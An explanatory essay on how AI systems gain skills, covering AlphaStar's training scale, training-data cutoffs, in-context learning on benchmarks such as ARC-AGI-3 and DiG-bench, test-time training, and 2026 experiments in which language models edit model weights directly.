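In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Twelve versions then trained by reinforcement learning in a league for 44 days. Three were the main players, and the other nine were trained to find weaknesses in them or in the league as a whole. The final main players ranked above 99.8% of ranked players.

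The researchers don't give the total amount of play, but it can be estimated from their other figures. Each version's training computer processed 50,000 steps a second and went through each step twice, so about 25,000 were new. A step covered 369 milliseconds of the game on average. Across 12 versions, that makes about 111,000 seconds of play every second. Over 44 days, it comes to about 13,300 years, or 1,100 years per version. A lower figure of up to 200 years per version also circulates. HEXUS, a technology news site, reported it for the earlier AlphaStar that DeepMind (2019) presented that January, which trained for 14 days.

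AlphaStar got all of its speed from running matches in parallel (p) and none from shorter games. Each version ran 16,000 matches at once, for a total of 192,000. Together they produced 111,000 seconds of play per second, so each match ran at 60% of normal speed or slower.

Once trained, AlphaStar no longer learned. A few weeks before the test, the game's publisher changed the set of maps in use. The researchers didn't retrain AlphaStar and had it play only on the four maps that remained from the old set. A good human player could probably have adjusted to a new map within a few games. The opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly measure how well it would play against people who faced it repeatedly.

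Pretraining shortens reading time in the same way. At 238 words a minute for 16 hours a day, a person would take about 135,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Developers complete training runs of this size in months. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects that runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile. Even a nine-month run would process the text about 180,000 times faster than the person could read it.

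### Paying for the training once

A course gives the skill only to the person who takes it, but a developer can copy a trained model's weights to as many computers as it can afford. Once trained, AlphaStar needed only one high-end consumer graphics card to run. The Register (2019) calculated that renting its 384 training chips for the 44 days at Google's list price would have cost about $3.2 million, excluding staff and the ordinary processors that ran the games.

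Spreading a fixed cost over many uses is called amortisation. If training costs F, the model does m jobs and running it costs v per job, then

cost per job = F / m + v.

At $3.2 million, AlphaStar's training adds $3,200 to the cost of each game if it plays a thousand games, but about three cents if it plays 100 million. Likewise, if a model costs 10,000 times as much to train as a person, its training costs less per job than the person's once its copies have done more than 10,000 times as many jobs as the person will do in a career.

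Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He imagines a person who has to read every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because it would take longer than a lifetime and a graduate could work on only one project at a time. But a model's training can serve billions of sessions, so developers can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient".

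Running costs can be low too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A job with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens therefore costs 45 cents, which presumably includes a contribution to the cost of training.

Copying also makes extra hardware more valuable. In an essay on training once and deploying many copies, Epoch AI models output as proportional to

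I × T^c,

where T is the computation spent on training and I the computation spent on running copies. Doubling I doubles the number of copies and therefore the output. Doubling T makes every copy more efficient, by an amount that depends on c, which Epoch AI puts at around 1 with substantial uncertainty. A developer with twice as many chips can double both, and if c is 1, output quadruples.

Epoch AI points out that developers can trade training costs against running costs only over a few orders of magnitude, so the fourfold gain can't repeat forever. The formula also leaves out the fall in prices that might follow such a rise in output. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that developers will be able to run fewer copies at once if models depend on more computation per request to perform well.

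The larger limit is m itself, because copies can share training only if their jobs require the same knowledge. StarCraft has the same rules everywhere, but one hospital's way of ordering supplies is useful only in that hospital, so the training needed to learn it can be spread only over that hospital's jobs. Patel accepts that some jobs, including software engineering, involve daily problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

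### From new information to new weights

Knowledge that goes out of date also limits m, because the training has to prove worthwhile before the next change. To gauge how quickly developers can retrain, the table uses their own documents, which give the date of the newest training data, called the cutoff. The sources are OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, a training-data summary from Google (2026), and three Anthropic pages (*Claude Opus 5*, *Models overview* and the specifications for Claude Opus 4.5).

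| Model | Cutoff | Release | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |

A wait of a few months is now normal, but it can be longer than the table suggests because a new model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. News from early February therefore didn't get into the weights of an Opus model until late July, nearly six months later.

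An update can also be partial. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on data up to August 2025 but considers its knowledge reliable only up to May 2025. Models then stay in service for a long time. Anthropic won't retire Claude Opus 5 before 24 July 2027, when its newest training data will be 14 months old.

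A three-month lag hardly matters for a tax rule that changes once a year, but it rules out storing a weekly price list in the weights. A model can still look up the prices. The cutoffs also describe only the text a model was trained on. A new skill may take longer to learn, because somebody first has to build practice tasks and a way to check the answers.

### Practice that nobody can hurry

DeepMind could run as many games as it had chips for. In most work outside software, the time an example takes and the number that can happen at once depend on something other than computing power.

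| Source of experience | What fixes τ | What caps p |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | How fast cells grow or reactions finish | Equipment, samples and staff |
| Patients | How long an illness takes to respond | People who have it and agree to take part |
| Robots | The speed of safe physical movement | Robots and people to supervise them |
| Markets | The wait for prices or sales to respond | One economy, which large trades disturb |
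| One firm's private practice | How long a case takes | The firm's own cases |

Suppose a treatment takes a year to show its effect and only 1,000 suitable patients are available at a time. If a doctor can learn to use it well from ten patients, a learner that needs 10,000 times as many will need 100,000 patients, which will take 100 years. A faster chip would shorten that by only a few seconds. A similar problem arises in research fields with little data.

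Raising p in the physical world takes more machines and people, because developers can't copy a robot arm as they copy a game of StarCraft. Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work. Patel gives no source for the millions of hours, and the person has already spent years using their own hands. The robots' hardware may also explain part of the gap. A thousand people, each operating a robot for eight hours a day, would need 125 days to record one million hours. Recording them in one day would take 125,000 robots and 125,000 operators.

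Money may not help at all when a model has to learn a firm's private practice. Suppose an insurer settles 200 unusual disputes a year and a new employee becomes competent after seeing 20 of them. A learner that needs 10,000 times as many would have to wait 1,000 years for enough cases. That ratio is probably far too high for a model that has already read a great deal about insurance. If the model needs only ten times as many cases as the employee, it would wait one year, or not at all if the insurer has kept good records of past disputes.

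A developer could raise p by pooling cases from many insurers, but insurers' practices differ and they may not want to share their cases. Anthropic states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, or data that users have explicitly permitted. A firm that keeps its files private can't always train the model itself. OpenAI lists fine-tuning as "not supported" for GPT-6 Astra, so a firm that uses this model through OpenAI's API has to supply its private practice as text in the context.

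## How well can a model learn something new without changing its weights?

In-context learning is learning from material in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. For example, an insurer that can't retrain a model can put past disputes in the prompt and see whether the model picks up the firm's practice. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on memory in language models, a handful of demonstrations can teach a model a new notation or writing style, often about as efficiently as they would teach a person.

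### Learning a notation from three cases

Suppose a prompt contains an invented symbol and three cases of its use,

1 ◊ 1 = 6, 2 ◊ 1 = 9, 1 ◊ 2 = 8,

and then asks for 4 ◊ 5. If the learner assumes that a ◊ b means xa + yb + z, where x, y and z are whole numbers from 0 to 9, it starts with 1,000 possible rules. The first case leaves 28 of them, the second leaves four, and the third leaves only 3a + 2b + 1, so the answer is 23. Three cases are enough only because of this prior, and a language model gets its priors from pretraining.

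Attention lets the cases affect the answer. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key, and the larger the product, the more of that earlier token's value it adds to its calculation for the current token. Induction heads, which small BabyLM models lack, use attention to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Copying would answer 2 ◊ 1 but not 4 ◊ 5, which isn't among the cases.

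Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do more than copy. Gradient descent is the name for the usual way of adjusting weights in training, one small step at a time. Suppose a small separate model learns our rule this way. It represents each case by the inputs x = (a, b, 1) and the answer y, and all its weights start at zero. After one step of size η, its prediction for a new input x′ is

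η × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x′),

where the sum runs over the cases and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A simplified attention layer computes exactly the same thing if the cases supply the keys xᵢ and values yᵢ and the question supplies the query x′. For 4 ◊ 5, the three products are 10, 14 and 15, so a step of 0.07 gives

0.07 × (6 × 10 + 9 × 14 + 8 × 15) = 21.4.

A second step, which another layer could carry out, gives 21.9, and many more steps would approach 23. The attention layers behave like a model trained on the three cases, although their weights have not changed.

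When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on problems like this, the networks' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. Researchers dispute whether large language models work the same way, since they learn from ordinary text and use a more complicated form of attention. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared learning from a prompt with gradient descent in pretrained models and found that the two respond differently to the order of the examples. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, though it doesn't change the sum above. The model may also be recognising a rule from pretraining rather than working out a new one.

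### Games without instructions

To measure how efficiently models learn in context, researchers need tasks that pretraining can't have covered. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games made for this purpose by an organisation that Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

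The score is based on the number of actions a player needs, which makes it a measure of sample efficiency, with one action as the unit of experience. If people need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with h / a capped at 1.15. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore scores 1%. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. Testing stops if a model uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so finishing at the last moment earns 4%. Reasoning between moves costs nothing.

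The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but it had ten people try each game and kept only those that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on semi-private games |
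|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's adapter | September | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

A model would get the first score by finishing only the opening level at human speed in about one game out of 13. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores rose from almost nothing to a perfect score between July and November. By then Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That page doesn't list the harness used for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the result with the adapter.

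### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both September tests, so the 37-point difference came from what the harness let it keep between moves.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a difference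 in the same direction.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness keeps the notes a model writes, while the provider's adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the adapter, but 62.7% at the highest setting with the standard harness. Oddly, with the standard harness it scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its working into the visible text, which the harness keeps.

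ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare all companies' models under the same conditions, and it seems the fairer test for that purpose. But a person playing the game remembers why they made their last move, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people.

Neither harness includes instructions on how to play. Some earlier ones did, but their benefits didn't carry over to new games. With a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

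With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that models able to finish the games would still need much more exploration than people. Instead, models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

By this measure, the best models now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than most people need. But the models do far more computation per action. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

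### How new were the games?

The rise might partly reflect practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an accident, and that the older model also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3.

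*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), a second set of games, gives a better idea of what makes such games hard. In each of its 70 games, the player sees only a short string of text. The rules are deliberately strange. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, Knaves tell the truth when Knights outnumber them. Many games have a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their moves.

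At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, although the players were mostly keen puzzle solvers and some attempts took over an hour. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. Given a short description of the rules, but no advice on strategy, Gemini won 69. It could plan and keep track of the game well, so its main difficulty was finding out the rules. On levels that both Gemini and people beat, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49, but this comparison leaves out every level where Gemini learned too little to win.

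Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. When Battleday and colleagues translated five of the benchmark's games into text, Gemini beat all five in about as many steps as people took. Their basic harness also kept the model's reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using text and how much from keeping the reasoning. Either way, the lowest ARC-AGI-3 scores understated what models could learn in context.

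More elaborate harnesses didn't help on DiG-bench. Prime Agent, a product that runs Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better than plain Opus 5 on DiG-bench's two hardest groups of games. The models in the basic harness together won nine of those 20 games. The tests ended in August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so a current model may do much better.

### Learning from a book

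At work, new knowledge more often comes from documents than from experiments. An early test of whether models can learn this way used Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Tanzer and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave models a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. On a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, the best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, and a person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. A year later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the materials in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

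However, the model may not have learned much from the grammar. Seth Aycock and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro used explanations very well in DiG-bench, but those were a few compact rules about a small world. A grammar contains hundreds of rules and exceptions that affect each other, and a single sentence may depend on several of them.

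*CL-bench*, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in early 2026, tests this kind of learning with invented legal systems, product manuals and experimental data. The best of the ten models it tested, GPT-5.1, which is now several versions old, solved 23.7% of the tasks. A model has to meet every requirement of a task to solve it, and tasks have about 17 requirements on average, so a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The result suggests that models of that generation often learned most of a document but missed a detail, which could change the outcome of an insurance dispute, for example.

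### What fits in the context

Suppose the file on one insurance dispute takes up 10,000 tokens. A million-token window would easily hold the 20 disputes that make a new employee competent, which come to 200,000 tokens, but not the firm's 200 disputes a year, which come to two million.

Even text that fits costs money each time the model uses it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so sending the 20 files costs $1.60 per request. The price falls to $0.04 if the provider has kept its processed version of the text from an earlier request. Longer text also takes more computation per token, because standard attention compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

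Models can also get worse as the context fills. Battleday and colleagues noticed this informally with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI reports a slight effect in its own models. New material can interfere with what a model learned earlier. The continual-learning essay describes an experiment in which a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of its ability to translate Manchu after it received the Kalamang material. Adding parts to the model whose weights change during use largely prevented the loss.

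None of this learning outlasts the session. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. People with this condition often manage with diaries and notebooks, and developers have given models similar aids.

### Notes for the next session

Retrieval keeps documents outside the model. When a request arrives, the system searches them for relevant passages and adds those to the context. The insurer could store all 200 disputes this way and show the model only the five most similar to a new one. This works if the search finds the right five, but it may miss a lesson from a motor claim that also applies to a flood claim, because the two files have few words in common.

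Notes are shorter and don't depend on a search. Coding agents, which are models that do programming work with software tools, can load a file of instructions about a project at the start of each session, and chatbots can keep a summary of facts about a user. Compaction similarly summarizes hours of work within a long task in a few thousand tokens, covering decisions, changes and unfinished jobs. Developers have also trained models to manage their own context. In one method, Context-Folding, the model opens a separate branch for each subtask and keeps only a summary of it, which cuts the active context to about a tenth.

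Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 were unusually good. It invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game, first to find routes, then to handle combat and moving guards. The notes and programs helped it with later levels of the same game.

Such notes could in principle let an agent improve at a job over weeks, but ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench can't test that, because players start each game without notes from other games. In an older experiment, *Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time, with a notepad and searchable storage. Some runs made good profits, but every model also had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery dates or got stuck on something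 irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. The failures didn't cluster around the time the context filled up, so running out of context was probably not the cause.

Those models date from early 2025. Profit is also a poor measure of learning, since a business can grow while its manager keeps making the same mistakes. A better test would give the same new disputes to an agent with three months of notes and to a fresh copy of the same model, then compare their decisions.

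## How does test-time training adapt a model during use?

Test-time training briefly trains a model on the problem it is about to answer, which puts what it learns into its weights. An agent can instead keep lessons in notes that carry over from one session to the next, but the model has to reread them every time.

The system takes the input, builds a training objective from it, takes a few steps of gradient descent on some of the weights, and answers with the adjusted weights. It then either restores the old weights or keeps the new ones. Each step follows the usual rule,

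θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; x),

where θ stands for the weights in training, x for the input and L for the loss on the objective built from x. ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Ordinary training uses the same rule, but it averages the loss over many examples and finishes before anyone uses the model.

During use, x comes without its answer, so L has to come from something else. In 2020, Yu Sun and colleagues rotated each new photo given to an image classifier by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to identify the rotation. Nobody had to label the photo, and training on a foggy picture in this way made the network better at recognising what was in it. For a language model, L can come from worked examples in the prompt, from the text it is reading, or from a program that scores its attempts.

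### Training fewer weights

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the training algorithm typically stores a slope and two running averages for every weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a "rank" of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Training changes only these numbers. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and removing BA restores the original model exactly. However, the adapter can change the matrix's output only along eight directions.

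### One puzzle at a time

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) applied test-time training to ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original puzzle set. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid.

For a puzzle with three example pairs, the researchers made three practice problems by hiding each pair's answer in turn and having the model predict it from the other two pairs. They then rotated and mirrored the grids, swapped colours and reordered the pairs to produce as many as 250 problems. For each puzzle, they trained a new LoRA adapter on these problems before the model gave its answer.

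On a sample of 80 puzzles, a one-billion-parameter model solved 5 without test-time training and 29 with it. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 53% on the public evaluation puzzles. Combined with a system that wrote programs, it scored 61.9%, about the same as an average person.

The model had the same three pairs in its prompt either way, so it did more with the same number of examples. But part of the gain came from the researchers' knowledge that a puzzle's rule usually still holds when the grid is turned on its side. Without these transformations, the small model solved only 13 of the 80. An insurer has no equally safe way to turn one flood claim into 80. The method was also slow, taking about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100, a data-centre chip, or roughly seven minutes each.

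Other methods soon overtook test-time training. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by reasoning at length with its weights fixed, and the leading models now solve nearly all of them. These models also scored high on ARC-AGI-3 without updating their weights during play. Test-time training stayed in use longer among small models, and leading entries in ARC Prize's 2025 contest, which limited computing power, still used it.

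### A memory that trains as it reads

Akyürek and colleagues ran a separate round of training before each answer, but training can also happen while a network processes text. A standard transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. Recurrent networks keep a summary of fixed size, which needs less memory and computation but loses information. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), Sun and colleagues replaced the summary with a small model that trains on every token or small batch of tokens.

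This "TTT layer" computes a key k and a value v for each token, then trains the small model f to produce v when given k, using the loss

L = (f(k) − v)².

To recall something, the layer feeds f a query and uses the result. Suppose f multiplies its input by a single weight w, which starts at zero. If the text supplies k = 2 and v = 6, the loss is (2w − 6)² and its slope is −24, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to 2.4. If the same pair comes up again, the slope is −4.8 and w moves by 0.48, a fifth as far. The memory therefore changes more when the text differs more from what it already holds.

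Networks of this kind with up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted text about as well as transformers of the same size, or better. Their predictions also kept improving as the text grew past 16,000 tokens, while those of Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, stopped improving at that point.

Titans, a design from Google Research, uses a deeper network as the memory and adds momentum and decay. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, so after a surprising passage the memory also stores more of what follows. Decay lets old material fade. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a fine-tuned version scored above 90% with a million tokens of context on BABILong, which tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through a long text. The largest version had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens, so these experiments are only weak evidence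 of how the design would work in a leading model.

This form of test-time training lets a model use more text with less computation, but retrieval scores don't measure whether the model needs fewer examples to learn a skill. The system also needs extra computation and storage, because it has to compute gradients through the memory while it reads and keep a momentum value for each of the memory's weights. Providers normally save money by running many users' requests through one set of weights at once, which is harder when every user's memory has different weights.

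### Reading as training

The memory in these designs trains on an artificial task, matching keys to values. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues (2025) instead used the model's ordinary objective, predicting the next token. Their transformer can attend only to about the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens or so, it takes a gradient step on its prediction errors for those tokens, so reading 128,000 tokens takes 128 steps. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network change, and the researchers added fixed layers beside them to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

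An ordinary model may not benefit much from such steps, because nobody trained it to. Tandon and colleagues therefore included the steps in pretraining. With one step, their objective amounts to choosing starting weights θ that minimise

L(θ − η ∇L(θ; earlier text); later text).

The researchers looked for weights that would predict well after the update, even if those weights predicted less well before it. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

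Their largest models had three billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, their predictions improved as much as those of a transformer with full attention, and at that length they ran 2.7 times faster than the transformer. But training on short texts took 3.4 times as long, because it required computing how the slopes change. Full attention was also far better at finding one exact detail in a long text. The updates seem to keep the gist of a document but lose much of its wording, so a claims handler who needed a policy number would still want the file in the context.

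### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced TTT-Discover in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) for problems where people want a better solution than anyone has found. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 attempts at the same problem, often starting from its best earlier solutions. A program scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to update a LoRA adapter. The model makes 25,600 attempts in total, about a thousand times as many as DeepSeek-R1 made at each of its training questions.

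Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score r a weight proportional to e^(βr), where β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. If β were 100, an attempt scoring 0.95 would count 148 times as much as one scoring 0.90.

With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the method improved on the best known results for most of the problems the researchers tried. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about differences between two sets of whole numbers, it lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, an improvement of about 0.013%. The gain was larger in a contest to write fast code for graphics chips, where some of its programs ran up to twice as fast as the best previous entries.

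A run cost a few hundred dollars. It needed no examples of good solutions, so it could be used on problems where none exist, but it needed an enormous number of attempts and a scorer that could judge each one cheaply. The scorer also had to give slightly better failures slightly higher scores. Few problems outside mathematics and software meet these conditions.

### Editing weights directly

All these methods use gradient descent to set the new weights. In November 2026, several teams reported that a language model can instead write code that edits specific weights directly. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT started this work with a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million parameters, and asked it to make the smaller model better at mathematics.

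As Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-WSP*, Astra traced the model's failures to a single direction in two layers and removed it. For a direction u of length one, that means replacing a matrix W with

W′ = W − u uᵀW,

after which the matrix can no longer write anything along u. If u is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

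The small model's main fault was that it repeated itself until it hit the token limit. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, 93% of its answers hit that limit before the edit and 33.1% did afterward. Its score on an instruction-following test also rose from 21% to 62.3%, so Astra had evidently repaired a fault that affected every kind of answer, rather than teaching the model mathematics. Astra found no significant improvement for Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely gets stuck repeating itself. The successful session took 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who wasn't involved, suggests that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same.

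In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights. They gave the model access to those weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python session that blocked gradients. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its ideas. In the main set of eight sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another edit gained 4.0 points.

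Each of the eight sessions started from the model's original weights, so the gains don't build on each other. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but the rise reflects the order in which the better edits happened to come. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer (a kind of attention that needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory), and fewer answers again ran out of tokens.

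The same model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The repair took the copy from 0% to 33%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. This fault was unusually easy to spot because the damaged matrix contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size for that matrix, while no comparable matrix had one above about 162 times.

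### Is the model doing the work?

In tests by Fan and colleagues, models with four and nine billion parameters broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and one with two billion made no edit. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, but each smaller model had only one session working on its own weights.

Ling and colleagues got large gains from a model smaller than any of these, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model proposed edits to itself, and an outside program tested each one and kept those that raised the model's practice scores. The model seemed to understand its edits poorly. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid. Its entire explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." It explained another by saying that it was undoing a multiplication by −1.9795, when the edit multiplied by that number.

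The researchers compared these edits with random ones and with Astra's two published edits.

| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Astra's simpler edit | 22.0% | 13.8% |
| Best single random edit | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Random search | 32.8% | 13.6% |
| Self-editing, similar search | 31.9% | 17.3% |
| Self-editing, best result | 62.2% | 32.2% |
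| Astra's best edit | 66.9% | 49.5% |

Random search did as well as self-editing on GSM8K. On MATH500 it found nothing with the same number of tries, and needed about 70% more to reach 13.6%. The best self-editing results came after the researchers listed the layers in order instead of shuffling them. The model then made 62% of its valid edits in the first layer on the list, which happened to be a good place for them. Random search didn't get the same help, so the table can't show how much of the gain from 32% to 62% came from the model's judgement. These results are also the best of many runs. Ordinary runs with the ordered list gained about 25 points on GSM8K and 8 on MATH500.

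The winning edits from the ordered list all changed a setting that controls how quickly the first layer forgets, and the best edit by Fan and colleagues changed a related setting throughout the network. Both teams used Qwen3.5 models, so they may have found a weakness of that family rather than a general way to improve a model.

This work is too new to support firm conclusions. Ling and colleagues reran Astra's best edit and confirmed that it works, but they did not confirm that Astra can reliably find others like it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), which was produced by an automated newsroom, found no independent replication of Fan and colleagues' self-editing result as of 26 November.

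If the results hold up, the method's main attraction will be how little computation it needs. Each of the best sessions that Fan and colleagues describe took a few hours on one graphics chip, and the edited model needs no extra computation per answer. The method can also work with few examples. One edit, which gained 1.1 points, used a direction that the model had estimated from 40 of its own answers, though the model needed further practice problems to test the result.

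### Why a solved problem need not leave a skill

In the update rule, L(θ; x) depends only on the current problem, so training on that problem can make the model worse at others. Suppose two problems share one weight w. Problem A has the loss (w − 3)² and problem B has (w + 1)². At w = 1, the loss is 4 on both. Training on A moves w towards 3, where A's loss is zero but B's is 16. If B comes next, it is better to reset w to 1 before training on B.

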